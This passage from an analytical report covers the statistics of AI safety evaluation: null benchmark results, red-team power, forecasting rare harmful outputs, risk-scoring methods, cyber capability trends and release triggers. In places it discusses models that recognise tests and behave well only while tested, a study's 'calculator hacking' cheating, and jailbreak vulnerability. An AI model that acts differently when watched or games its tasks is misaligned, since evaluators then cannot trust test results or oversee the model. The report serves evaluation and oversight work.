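A ratio of 1 means the result favors neither rate, and a ratio near 0 is strong evidence for the lower rate. Multiplying the odds of the higher rate by this ratio gives its new odds.

Suppose an evaluator thinks a model's harm rate is equally likely to be 0.1% or 0.05%. The chance of seeing no failures in 520 trials is 59% at the higher rate and 77% at the lower one, so the likelihood ratio is 0.77. The probability of the higher rate falls only from 50% to 44%. If the two equally likely rates are instead 1% and 0.5%, the same result gives a ratio of 0.07, and the probability of the higher rate falls from 50% to 7%.

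In that second case, though, finding no failures would be surprising at either rate. It would happen 0.5% of the time if the harm rate were 1%, and 7% of the time if it were 0.5%. An evaluator who finds none should consider explanations other than these two rates. The true rate may be well below 0.5%, the judge may be missing harmful outputs, or the model may have recognised the test.

Solving the formula for n gives the number of clean trials needed to reach a target ratio:

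n = ln(target ratio) / ln[(1 − p_high) / (1 − p_low)]

When the lower rate is half the higher rate, p_high, and both are small, the evaluator needs about −2 × ln(target ratio) / p_high trials. Each time the harm becomes ten times rarer, the evaluator needs ten times as many trials.

| Higher rate (the lower is half of it) | Likelihood ratio after 520 clean trials | Clean trials to halve the odds | Clean trials to cut the odds tenfold |
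|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.07 | 138 | 458 |
| 0.1% | 0.77 | 1,386 | 4,602 |
| 0.01% | 0.97 | 13,862 | 46,049 |
| 0.001% | 0.997 | 138,629 | 460,514 |

Kaur assumes that an evaluator could feasibly run at most 100,000 trials. Even that many trials without a failure would not halve the odds if the higher rate is below about 0.0014%, or one in 72,000. For harms that rare, Kaur argues that developers should look for other kinds of evidence instead of building larger benchmarks. Kaur doesn't claim that any particular category of harm, such as help with biological weapons, is that rare, because nobody has good estimates of the rates.

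The limit falls to 0.0007%, or 7 in a million, if the alternative is a model that never produces the harm rather than one that produces it half as often. That is still far too high to rule out a harm that matters even if it occurs only once in a million requests.

Kaur also finds that no failures can be stronger evidence than a single failure. When a harm rate of 1% is compared with one of 0.5%, no failures in 520 trials gives a likelihood ratio of 0.07, and exactly one failure gives 0.15. Both results favour the lower rate, since a model with a harm rate of 1% would fail about five times on average. If the higher rate is twice the lower, as it is here, one failure in 520 is evidence for the higher rate only when that rate is below about 0.27%.

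One failure that testers can reproduce is nearly enough to show that a model can produce a harmful output, however many other trials produced no failures.

### Tests that distinguish safe models from unsafe ones

The same reasoning applies to red-team campaigns. Let q₁ be the chance that a campaign breaks an unsafe model, and q₀ the chance that it breaks an acceptably safe one. If the campaign finds nothing, the likelihood ratio for unsafe versus acceptably safe is (1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀).

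| Chance of breaking an unsafe model | Chance of breaking a safe model | Likelihood ratio if the campaign finds nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 0.11 |
| 90% | 85% | 0.67 |
| 90% | 90% | 1 |
| 99% | 90% | 0.10 |

The first three campaigns are equally likely to break an unsafe model, but the third is just as likely to break a safe one, so a null result from it is no evidence of safety. A null result from the first is strong evidence that a model is safe. A benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts without a failure to provide equally strong evidence that a harm rate is 0.05% rather than 0.1%.

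The strength of a null result as evidence of safety depends on how many times more often the campaign finds nothing in a safe model than in an unsafe one. Kaur describes it as depending on the gap between the two success rates, which isn't quite right. In the last row the gap is only 9 points, but a null result is slightly stronger evidence than in the first row, where the gap is 80 points. Campaigns like the one in the last row will rarely provide this evidence, however, because they break even safe models nine times out of ten.

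Testers can estimate q₁ by running the campaign on models they know to be unsafe. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such reference models but almost never report how often their tests catch them. Estimating q₀ is harder because it requires models known to be acceptable. Both estimates can mislead if the new model, unlike the reference models, behaves differently when it detects a test.

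When an expert sends 100 prompts, each based on the answer to the last, the whole campaign is one independent trial. Counting each prompt as a trial would make a null result look far stronger than it is. A second trial would need another expert to start again from the beginning.

### Combining several clean results

If two campaigns are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply. Two null results from the first campaign in the table would give a combined ratio of 0.11 × 0.11, or about 0.012. But campaigns that share prompts, judges or ideas about where to look tend to miss the same failures.

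Suppose two campaigns each detect 80% of unsafe models and never flag a safe one. A null result from either has a likelihood ratio of 0.2. If their misses are independent, both miss the same unsafe model 4% of the time, so two null results have a ratio of 0.04.

Now suppose that 15% of unsafe models have a flaw that neither campaign can find, perhaps because it appears only in a language that neither tests. The other misses happen by chance, independently in each campaign. Each campaign still detects 80% of unsafe models, but 15.3% of unsafe models now get past both. The table assumes that the model had a 50% chance of being unsafe before testing.

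| Campaigns that found nothing | Chance the model is unsafe, independent misses | Chance the model is unsafe, shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| 2 | 3.8% | 13.3% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 13.1% |
| 10 | Practically zero | 13.0% |

When the campaigns share a blind spot, the second adds little and the other eight add almost nothing. More campaigns of the same kind cannot bring the chance below 13%, but one that covers the missing language could.

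If a model recognised tests and behaved well during them, every campaign would have the same blind spot. Kaur makes a similar point using information theory. If all the results depend on a single decision the model makes about how to act when tested, together they can't reveal more about its safety than that decision does.

Testers could measure the overlap between two campaigns by running both on 100 reference models with planted flaws. About four models would get past both if the misses were independent, compared with about 15 if the campaigns had the shared blind spot. This works only if the planted flaws are as varied as real ones, and testers may be unable to plant a kind of flaw that none of them has thought of.

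Finding no failures is also weaker evidence of a low failure rate when prompts within a benchmark are related. If the 520 prompts came in families of ten, with a correlation of 0.1 between answers within a family, the upper bound would rise from 0.57% to about 1.1%. Kaur warns that this adjustment is only approximate when there are no failures.

### Forecasting failures that no test has produced

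One harmless answer to a request doesn't show that the next will be harmless. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five open models without jailbreaks. With one answer per request, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74%. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

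Some of these increases may come from the judge's false alarms, which accumulate over repeated attempts. A judge that flags only one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer to 63% of requests here, even if the model never did anything wrong.

Repeated sampling can also measure how close each request comes to causing a failure. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines a request's elicitation probability as the chance that one answer to it shows the harmful behaviour. A test may produce no failures but still show that some requests have a probability of one in 1,000 and others one in a billion. The researchers use the highest probabilities in a small test to forecast the highest among the much larger number of requests after release.

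One forecasting method converts each request's elicitation probability p, the chance that the request produces the failure, to a score, −ln(−ln p). It fits a straight line to the ten highest scores, relating each to the logarithm of the share of requests that score at least as high. Extending the line estimates the highest elicitation probability in a larger set of requests.

Suppose the worst of 100 requests typically has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁴, and the worst of 1,000 has 10⁻³. Multiplying the number of requests by ten has reduced the size of the exponent from 4 to 3, a factor of 0.75. The line implies that each further tenfold increase reduces it by the same factor, to 2.25 and then about 1.69. This gives a forecast of 0.6% for the worst of 10,000 requests and 2% for the worst of 100,000. If the second measurement had been twice as high by chance, at 2 in 1,000, the forecast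 for 100,000 requests would be about 6%.

Jones and colleagues tested the method with questions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each question, an AI model wrote 100,000 requests. The researchers used between 100 and 1,000 of them to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were wrong by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. A simpler method that fitted a curve to all the requests was wrong by 2.4 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 250.

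The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. If that figure and the average error cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by an average of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 3,000). So most forecasts were useful but a minority were very bad, and a developer can't know in advance which kind they have. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

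In most of these tests, the researchers measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes much less compute than sampling answers. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, they sampled real answers and checked each one for a key term. The average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 1.5. But with 100 to 500 answers per request, they couldn't measure probabilities much below 1%, so this result is weak evidence about very rare failures.

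The method has several assumptions:

- The test requests come from the same distribution as the requests after release.
- Attackers don't adapt their requests to the model's answers.
- The ten highest scores are far enough into the tail for the straight line to hold.
- The line continues to hold well beyond the data. The researchers tested it on sets up to about 1,000 times as large as the original, but a popular model answers billions of requests.

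The second assumption is the least realistic for deliberate misuse, because real attackers build on whatever works. The first is more plausible for accidental failures in ordinary use, when a developer can draw test requests from past conversations.

Even small differences in wording can change the chance of a harmful answer. When Angell and colleagues had another AI model reword requests without trying to make them more effective, that chance often changed by several orders of magnitude. In one case, it rose from about one in a million to 19%.

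Angell and colleagues also measure such small probabilities with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They alter the model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more often, then weight each answer by how probable it would have been from the original model. This requires access to the model's weights. Forecasts based on 30% of the reworded requests matched the worst cases in the other 70%. However, the random split put different wordings of the same request on both sides, so the match doesn't show that the forecasts work for entirely new requests.

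In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate the probabilities of rare events without access to a model's weights by splitting each event into less rare steps. For example, if a tenth of prompts cause fairly long answers, a tenth of those cause very long ones, and a tenth of those cause extremely long ones, the chance of an extremely long answer is one in 1,000. The results varied substantially with how the researchers generated the prompts. The researchers describe the probabilities as a way to compare models under controlled conditions, not as estimates of what happens in real use.

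In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI checked forecasts against real use. They took past ChatGPT conversations and had a new model write the next response. Before checking what happened after the release of GPT-5.4, they registered the hypothesis that no new kind of misbehaviour would occur in 0.003% or more of responses. Stating the threshold in advance makes a null result easier to interpret. By the rule of three, a test needs about 100,000 responses to have a 95% chance of including at least one case at that rate.

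Williams and colleagues' worst forecast was for a form of cheating called calculator hacking. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They attribute most of this error to differences between the simulated tools and the real ones. Across all 20 kinds of misbehaviour, the forecasts were no better on average than assuming rates would stay the same as for the previous model. The researchers used the same AI graders before and after release, so any misbehaviour the graders can't recognise would be missing from both the forecasts and the rates measured after release.

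### A tenfold rise behind clean reports

Suppose the rate of a rare harm rises steadily across five successive models from one developer, from one in 100,000 requests to one in 10,000. If users make a million such requests a month, harmful answers rise from 10 a month to 100.

The developer tests each model on 520 fresh requests. The five failure rates add up to about 21.6 per 100,000, so the expected number of failures across all five tests is 520 × 0.000216, or 0.11. The chance that all five tests find no failures is therefore about 89%. If the rate had stayed at one in 100,000, that chance would have been 97%.

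| Requests tested per model | All five reports clean, steady rate | All five reports clean, tenfold rise | Likelihood ratio for a rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 520 | 97% | 89% | 0.92 |
| 2,100 | 90% | 64% | 0.71 |
| 10,000 | 61% | 12% | 0.19 |

With 520 requests per model, someone who initially thought a tenfold rise in the harm rate and a steady rate were equally likely would still give the rise a 48% chance after five reports of no failures. A chart of the reported harm rates would show a flat line at zero. The 95% upper bounds would also form a flat line, at 0.57%, which is 57 times the fifth model's true rate.

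With 100,000 requests per model, the expected number of failures would rise from one for the first model to ten for the fifth, and the evaluator could see the trend. With fewer resources, the evaluator could instead measure the elicitation probabilities of the same requests on every model. If the highest ones rose tenfold from the first model to the fifth, the evaluator could see the danger growing while ordinary tests still produced no failures. But this would miss a rise caused by new kinds of request that weren't in the test.

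## From capability and red-team results to a judgement about risk

An evaluator can combine a capability result and a safeguard result into one estimate of risk only if both concern the same harm. Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5 don't meet this condition. The influence-campaign score, which rose, concerns harm that a user does with the model's help, while the prompt-injection rate, which fell from 5.5% to 2.0%, concerns harm done to the user by an outsider.

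These two risks may well have moved in opposite directions. Opus 5 would be somewhat more useful for an influence campaign if someone got past its refusals, though neither score measures how hard that is. An attacker is less likely to hijack Opus 5, so the hijacking risk has fallen unless a hijacked Opus 5 would do at least 2.75 times as much damage.

### Multiplying two probabilities

For a single kind of misuse, the simplest model is

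chance of harm per attempt = chance that the safeguard fails × chance that the model's help is enough

Suppose an older model's safeguards fail on 10% of attempts and a newer model's on 4%, while the chance that the model's help is enough to cause harm rises from 20% to 60%. The chance of harm per attempt therefore rises from 2.0% to 2.4%. Although the safeguards fail less than half as often, the help is three times as likely to be enough, so the failure rate would have had to fall to 3.3% to keep the chance of harm at 2.0%.

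More attempts also mean more harm. With 10,000 attempts a month, successful misuse rises from 200 cases to 240 with the better model. If that model also attracts 50% more attempts, it rises to 360. Anterola and colleagues calculate the expected harm from one kind of attack as the number of attempts × the chance of success × the harm per success. They then subtract the harm that attackers would do without AI and add up the results for all kinds of attack.

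Multiplying the two averages assumes that safeguards fail equally often for attackers who can use the model's help well and for those who can't. Suppose one attacker in ten is skilled. The newer model's safeguards fail 31% of the time for skilled attackers and 1% for the others, and its help is enough for 96% of skilled attackers and 56% of the others. The averages are still 4% and 60%, but the chance of harm per attempt is 3.5%, not the 2.4% given by multiplying them. Multiplying the averages overstates the risk if a developer puts the strongest safeguards on the requests where the model would be most useful.

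The calculation also treats each attempt as separate, while a determined attacker keeps trying. With 50 independent tries, the attacker gets past the older model's safeguards 99.5% of the time and the newer model's 87% of the time. The chance that this attacker succeeds and then gets enough help rises from about 20% to 52%. That is a 2.6-fold increase, compared with an increase of a fifth in the risk per attempt. For such attackers, the expert time needed to get past the safeguards can be a better measure than the safeguards' failure rate. If the developer publishes the model's weights, users can remove the safeguards, so only capability matters.

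### A weighted risk score

Many assessments add up the evidence instead of multiplying it. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes semi-quantitative estimation, in which the assessor assigns numbers to qualitative judgements. A weighted risk score then weights these numbers and adds them.

If we set the older model's capability and safeguard failure rate in the example above to 100 each, the newer model's figures are 300 and 40. With equal weights, the risk score rises from 100 to 170. If capability gets only 20% of the weight, the score falls to 92. The score rises only if capability gets more than about 23% of the weight, and the test results don't determine what the weight should be. An assessor who rates each measure in five broad bands might move capability up one band and safeguard failures down one, and find no overall change.

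Adding the factors together also lets a high value for one make up for a low value for another, even where that can't happen in reality. Suppose one model has no safeguards but is useless to attackers, a second is very capable but has perfect safeguards, and a third has safeguards that fail half the time and gives enough help half the time. Averaging the rate of safeguard failure and the rate of sufficient help gives 50% for all three. Yet the first two pose no risk from this kind of misuse, while the third leads to harm on 25% of attempts.

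### Safety scores that track capability

An average of safety benchmarks may also partly measure general capability. *Safetywashing* (2024) found that, across dozens of models, scores on many safety benchmarks correlated highly with both general capability and training compute. A developer could therefore present an ordinary gain in capability as progress in safety.

A safety score might average ten benchmarks, seven of which mostly track capability. If a new model gains 10 points on each of those seven and loses 10 on each of the other three, the average rises by 4 points. The higher average makes the model look safer, even though it did worse on every benchmark that measures something other than capability.

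The finding doesn't apply to every safety measure. Resistance to attack, for example, was only weakly related to capability in the UK AI Security Institute's data. Averaging such a measure with benchmarks closely related to capability would hide the part of safety that developers have to work on separately.

An evaluator can estimate how well models of a given capability usually score on a safety benchmark and report how far a particular model's score is from that estimate. If models with an ECI of 150 typically score 70, a model at that level with a score of 75 is 5 points better than expected for its capability. But this adjustment can remove real improvements. A more capable model may misread fewer instructions, which makes its users safer. That gain is still weak evidence that total risk has fallen, because the same capability can make the model more useful to an attacker.

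### A threshold for each measure

Thresholds make weights unnecessary. Most developers' safety frameworks set limits on dangerous capabilities and require stronger protection when a model crosses a limit. A limit can also apply to a rate, as in Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration.

If the capability limit is 50%, the newer model in the example exceeds it and the older one doesn't, so an evaluator who looks only at that limit will conclude that risk has risen. An evaluator who looks only at a 5% limit on safeguard failures will conclude that risk has fallen, because the newer model meets that limit and the older one didn't. If the capability limit were 70%, neither model would exceed it, and an evaluator relying on it would miss a tripling of capability.

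Developers also define their limits differently. Anterola and colleagues compared three companies' cyber thresholds as of early 2026. OpenAI's described what a model can do, Google DeepMind's referred to additional expected harm "at severe scale", and Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold. In April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in 2 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI classified its cyber capability as "High". Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts but crossed no cyber threshold, because Anthropic's policy didn't have one. A list of crossed thresholds would therefore include GPT-5.5 but omit Mythos Preview, which did at least as well on this test.

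### A causal model of cyber attacks

A causal model sets out the steps from a capability to a harm and puts a probability on each. The organisation SaferAI has built nine such models for cyber attacks. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) use benchmark results to estimate expected yearly damage.

For each kind of attack, they first estimated the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success and the damage per success, assuming that attackers don't use AI. They split the chance of success into steps, such as getting into a network and then moving through it. They then asked how each number would change if attackers had a model that could solve benchmark tasks up to a certain difficulty. The tasks came from Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, and BountyBench, which uses real software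 vulnerabilities. A computer repeatedly drew values from the estimators' ranges and multiplied them to produce a distribution of yearly damage.

Nine cybersecurity experts made the estimates for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. This exercise took eight weeks and cost $10,000, according to SaferAI's *Quantitative AI risk assessment*. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to simulate five experts, and a human expert checked the results for implausible values.

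Anterola and colleagues multiplied SaferAI's step probabilities for the ransomware scenario and got an 8.4% chance that an attack succeeds. When they varied the chance of moving through the network from 50% to 80% and the chance of getting data out from 70% to 95%, the result ranged from about 5% to 12%. This range would be wider if they had varied the other steps too, and it isn't a confidence interval.

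Total damage is much less certain than the chance of success. The human experts' estimate of how much AI increases damage in this scenario could be more than ten times the simulated experts'. The two groups mostly agreed on probabilities, but the simulated experts' estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. If two of these quantities were each 70% lower, their product would be about 11 times smaller.

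According to the models, the AI systems of late 2025 increased expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios and reduced it in ransomware attacks on large companies and in espionage by states. The simulated experts argued that AI tools could mislead skilled attackers and slow them down. But Murray and colleagues also found that these estimators often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the original ones, which can lower the average by itself. For quantities, the method uses a distribution with

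average = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

If an estimator gives a range of 1 to 21 without AI, with a most likely value of 2, and a range of 1.5 to 5.5 with AI, with a most likely value of 2.5, the average falls from 5 to 2.8. The most likely value has risen by a quarter, but the average has fallen by more than 40% because the estimator lowered the top of the range. Such a fall is not evidence that AI reduces the risk.

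The risk models also leave out safeguards. Murray and colleagues assume attackers have full access to the AI system, because even leading AI models remain vulnerable to jailbreaks. In the earlier example, this assumption sets the first probability to 100% for both AI models, so risk triples instead of rising by a fifth. They suggest adding a factor for access as safeguards improve.

A commenter on SaferAI's summary objected that the number of attacks would rise sharply if they became very profitable, and that defenders would spend more if they were losing money. SaferAI's models treat these factors as independent and hold defences constant. The commenter would rather ask experts directly about total damage, so that the experts can account for such reactions. SaferAI replied that experts find narrow questions easier, and that each may have a different scenario in mind when answering a broad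 one. The commenter answered that experts who agree on narrow questions may still disagree about how to combine the answers. SaferAI hopes to ask both kinds of question, which would show how large that disagreement is.

The estimate from Anterola and colleagues' own model depends heavily on one input. They estimate that public access to a model like Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion a year to cyber damage. This figure scales with an estimate of all cybercrime damage from GovAI's *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs*, which is about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Varying only that input across its interval gives added damage of about $14 billion to $136 billion a year. Nearly three-quarters of the $67.9 billion comes from phishing and other common attacks, against which defenders can use AI too. If AI-assisted defence prevented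 half of that damage, the total would fall to $43.1 billion.

Any of the three methods can point in either direction on the same invented data:

| Method | A choice that makes risk rise | A choice that makes risk fall |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted score | Equal weights: 100 to 170 | 20% of the weight on capability: 100 to 92 |
| Thresholds | Capability limit of 50%: newly crossed | Limit of 5% on safeguard failures: newly met |
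| Causal model | Experts think the newer model's help is enough 60% of the time: 2.0% to 2.4% | Experts think it is enough 40% of the time: 2.0% to 1.6% |

The causal model still has an advantage, because the dispute in the last row is about a fact. Risk has risen if the newer model's help is sufficient more than 50% of the time, and researchers could test this by giving people the model and a realistic task. No experiment could settle the right weight for a risk score. But the field has not agreed on how to build causal models. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) points out that the code of practice for the EU's AI Act calls for "state of the art" risk modelling without defining it, and that there is no consensus on what it is.

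### The UK's cyber trend

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tracks one dangerous capability by estimating the length of cyber tasks that models can complete on their own. In November 2025, it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026, it revised its estimate of the doubling time since late 2024 to 4.7 months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, reports that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had since substantially exceeded both trends.

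A doubling time of 8 months means 2.8-fold growth a year, and one of 4.7 months means 5.9-fold. The second estimate probably covers many of the same months as the first, with newer models added, so the revision doesn't show that progress doubled in speed over the winter. AISI is unsure whether the two latest models represent a new trend. Because they come from different companies, a lucky result for one model is a less likely explanation, but a fault in the shared tasks could affect both.

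The series is strong evidence that capability is rising quickly, but a longer time horizon doesn't raise every attack's chance of success equally. On a curve like METR's, with a slope (β) of 0.6, one doubling of the horizon raises the chance of success from 4.7% to 8.3% on a task 32 times as long as the original horizon, and from 95% to 97% on a task 1/32 as long. The effect on risk depends on which attacks were just out of reach before the increase. It also depends on each attack's weakest step. If an attack has three steps with success chances of 90%, 90% and 10%, perfecting one of the easy steps raises overall success from 8.1% to 9%, while raising the hard step to 30% brings it to 24%.

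Test conditions also affect what a result implies about risk. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI's February estimate is for 80% reliability with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. On a different test, the 32-step network attack, Anterola and colleagues cite gains of up to 59% when the budget rose from 10 million to 100 million tokens, with no sign of levelling off. A fixed token limit makes models easier to compare but can understate what a well-funded attacker could do. But The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* notes that the simulated network had no active defences, so the results may overstate how well a model would do against a well-protected company.

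AISI also sees cyber skill as increasingly a by-product of general improvements in autonomy and programming. If so, a rise in the cyber series and a rise in the ECI are partly the same evidence, so an analyst shouldn't count them as two independent warnings.

The trend measures capability, but risk also depends on how well safeguards keep attackers from using that capability, how many people try, and how much damage they do. Defenders can also use the same models to find and repair weaknesses. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an organisation of central banks, says the net effect on cyber resilience will depend on whether attackers or defenders make better use of the models. AISI's series is a reason to think a rise in cyber risk is more likely, but it can't show that one has happened.

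### Counting incidents

Incidents provide a check from outside the laboratory, because they reflect safeguards, defences and attackers' choices all at once. But a count includes only the incidents that someone notices and reports:

recorded incidents = actual incidents × share recorded

If 1,000 incidents happen every year and the share that is recorded rises from 10% to 15%, the recorded count rises from 100 to 150 even though the number of incidents hasn't changed. If incidents rise from 1,000 to 1,200 while the recorded share falls from 10% to 7.5%, the count falls from 100 to 90. A new law that requires companies to report incidents would probably raise the count by increasing the share that is recorded.

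The unrecorded part can be very large. Anterola and colleagues cite $16.6 billion in losses reported to the FBI in 2024, compared with the estimate of $500 billion worldwide. The two figures cover different places and costs, so their ratio isn't a reporting rate, but reported losses are clearly a small part of the total. GovAI mainly uses surveys that ask large samples of people and businesses about their losses, which avoids the bias in what victims choose to report.

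GovAI also notes that a 20% rise in cybercrime damage, about $100 billion, would exceed commonly cited thresholds for severe harm. Researchers can't detect a 20% rise from estimates whose upper bound is ten times the lower bound if they use a new method each time. Repeating the same survey every year would work better, since any constant error would cancel out when comparing years.

An analyst can compare the number of AI-related incidents with the number of similar incidents that don't involve AI, reported through the same channel. If AI-related fraud reports rise from 100 to 180 while other fraud reports rise from 1,000 to 1,500, better reporting could explain a 50% increase in both. That would bring AI-related reports to 150, and the actual count is 20% higher. This comparison assumes that reporting improved equally for both, which is doubtful when AI is in the news. Victims also often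 can't tell whether an attacker used AI.

Incident counts are least useful for rare catastrophes. A year without a catastrophe is weak evidence that the risk is low, for the same reason that a short test without failures is weak evidence. The count also rises only after the harm has happened.

### Setting a trigger

Somebody still has to decide when the evidence justifies action, such as delaying a release or restricting access. Acting on a false alarm wastes money and keeps a useful model from people who would use it well, including defenders. Missing a real rise allows harm that action could have prevented. If action fully prevents that harm, it is worthwhile when

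chance that the rise is real > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed rise)

If missing a rise would do 20 times as much harm as a false alarm, the decision-maker should act once the chance of a rise exceeds about 5%. If the two would do equal harm, the threshold is 50%.

The same formula shows when a test is worth running. In the earlier acceleration example, an alarm left a 37% chance that the acceleration was real, and no alarm left a 3.9% chance. The result changes the decision only if a missed rise is between 1.7 and about 25 times as bad as a false alarm. Below that range, even an alarm doesn't justify action. Above it, action is justified even without one. Less burdensome responses, such as further testing, should therefore have a lower trigger than more burdensome ones.

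Anterola and colleagues propose a trigger for cyber capability based on the 32-step network attack. Developers would have to strengthen their safeguards once the lower confidence bound on a model's completion rate is above zero. With their method, a single completion in 10 runs already gives a lower bound of 0.25%, so any completion would trigger the rule, even the single lucky run that the bound is meant to guard against. A lower bound above 5% would require three completions in 10. Mythos Preview, with six, would meet this stricter rule, but GPT-5.5, with two, would not.

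| True completion rate | At least 1 completion in 10 runs | At least 3 in 10 runs | At least 1 in 50 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 0.01% | 39% |
| 5% | 40% | 1% | 92% |
| 20% | 89% | 32% | Almost 100% |
| 60% | Almost 100% | 99% | 100% |

About two times in three, the stricter rule would miss a model that completes a fifth of its attacks. That seems too often for a capability this dangerous, so acting on any completion is the better rule, even though the stated reason for it is wrong. The table also shows why the number of runs must stay fixed, as Anterola and colleagues recommend. A developer who ran 10 attempts instead of 50 would be much less likely to set off the trigger with the same model.

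The two errors also harm different people. The developer bears much of the loss from a delayed release, while the public bears most of the harm from a missed rise. Suppose a missed rise does society 20 times as much harm as a false alarm, and the developer bears all the loss from the delay but only a tenth of the harm from a missed rise. Then it is in the developer's interest to act only when the chance of a real rise exceeds 33%, although society would be better off if it acted above 5%. This is a reason for someone other than the developer to set the trigger. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, doesn't do this. As Anterola and colleagues note, it penalises developers for breaking their own frameworks, but not for falling short of a common standard.
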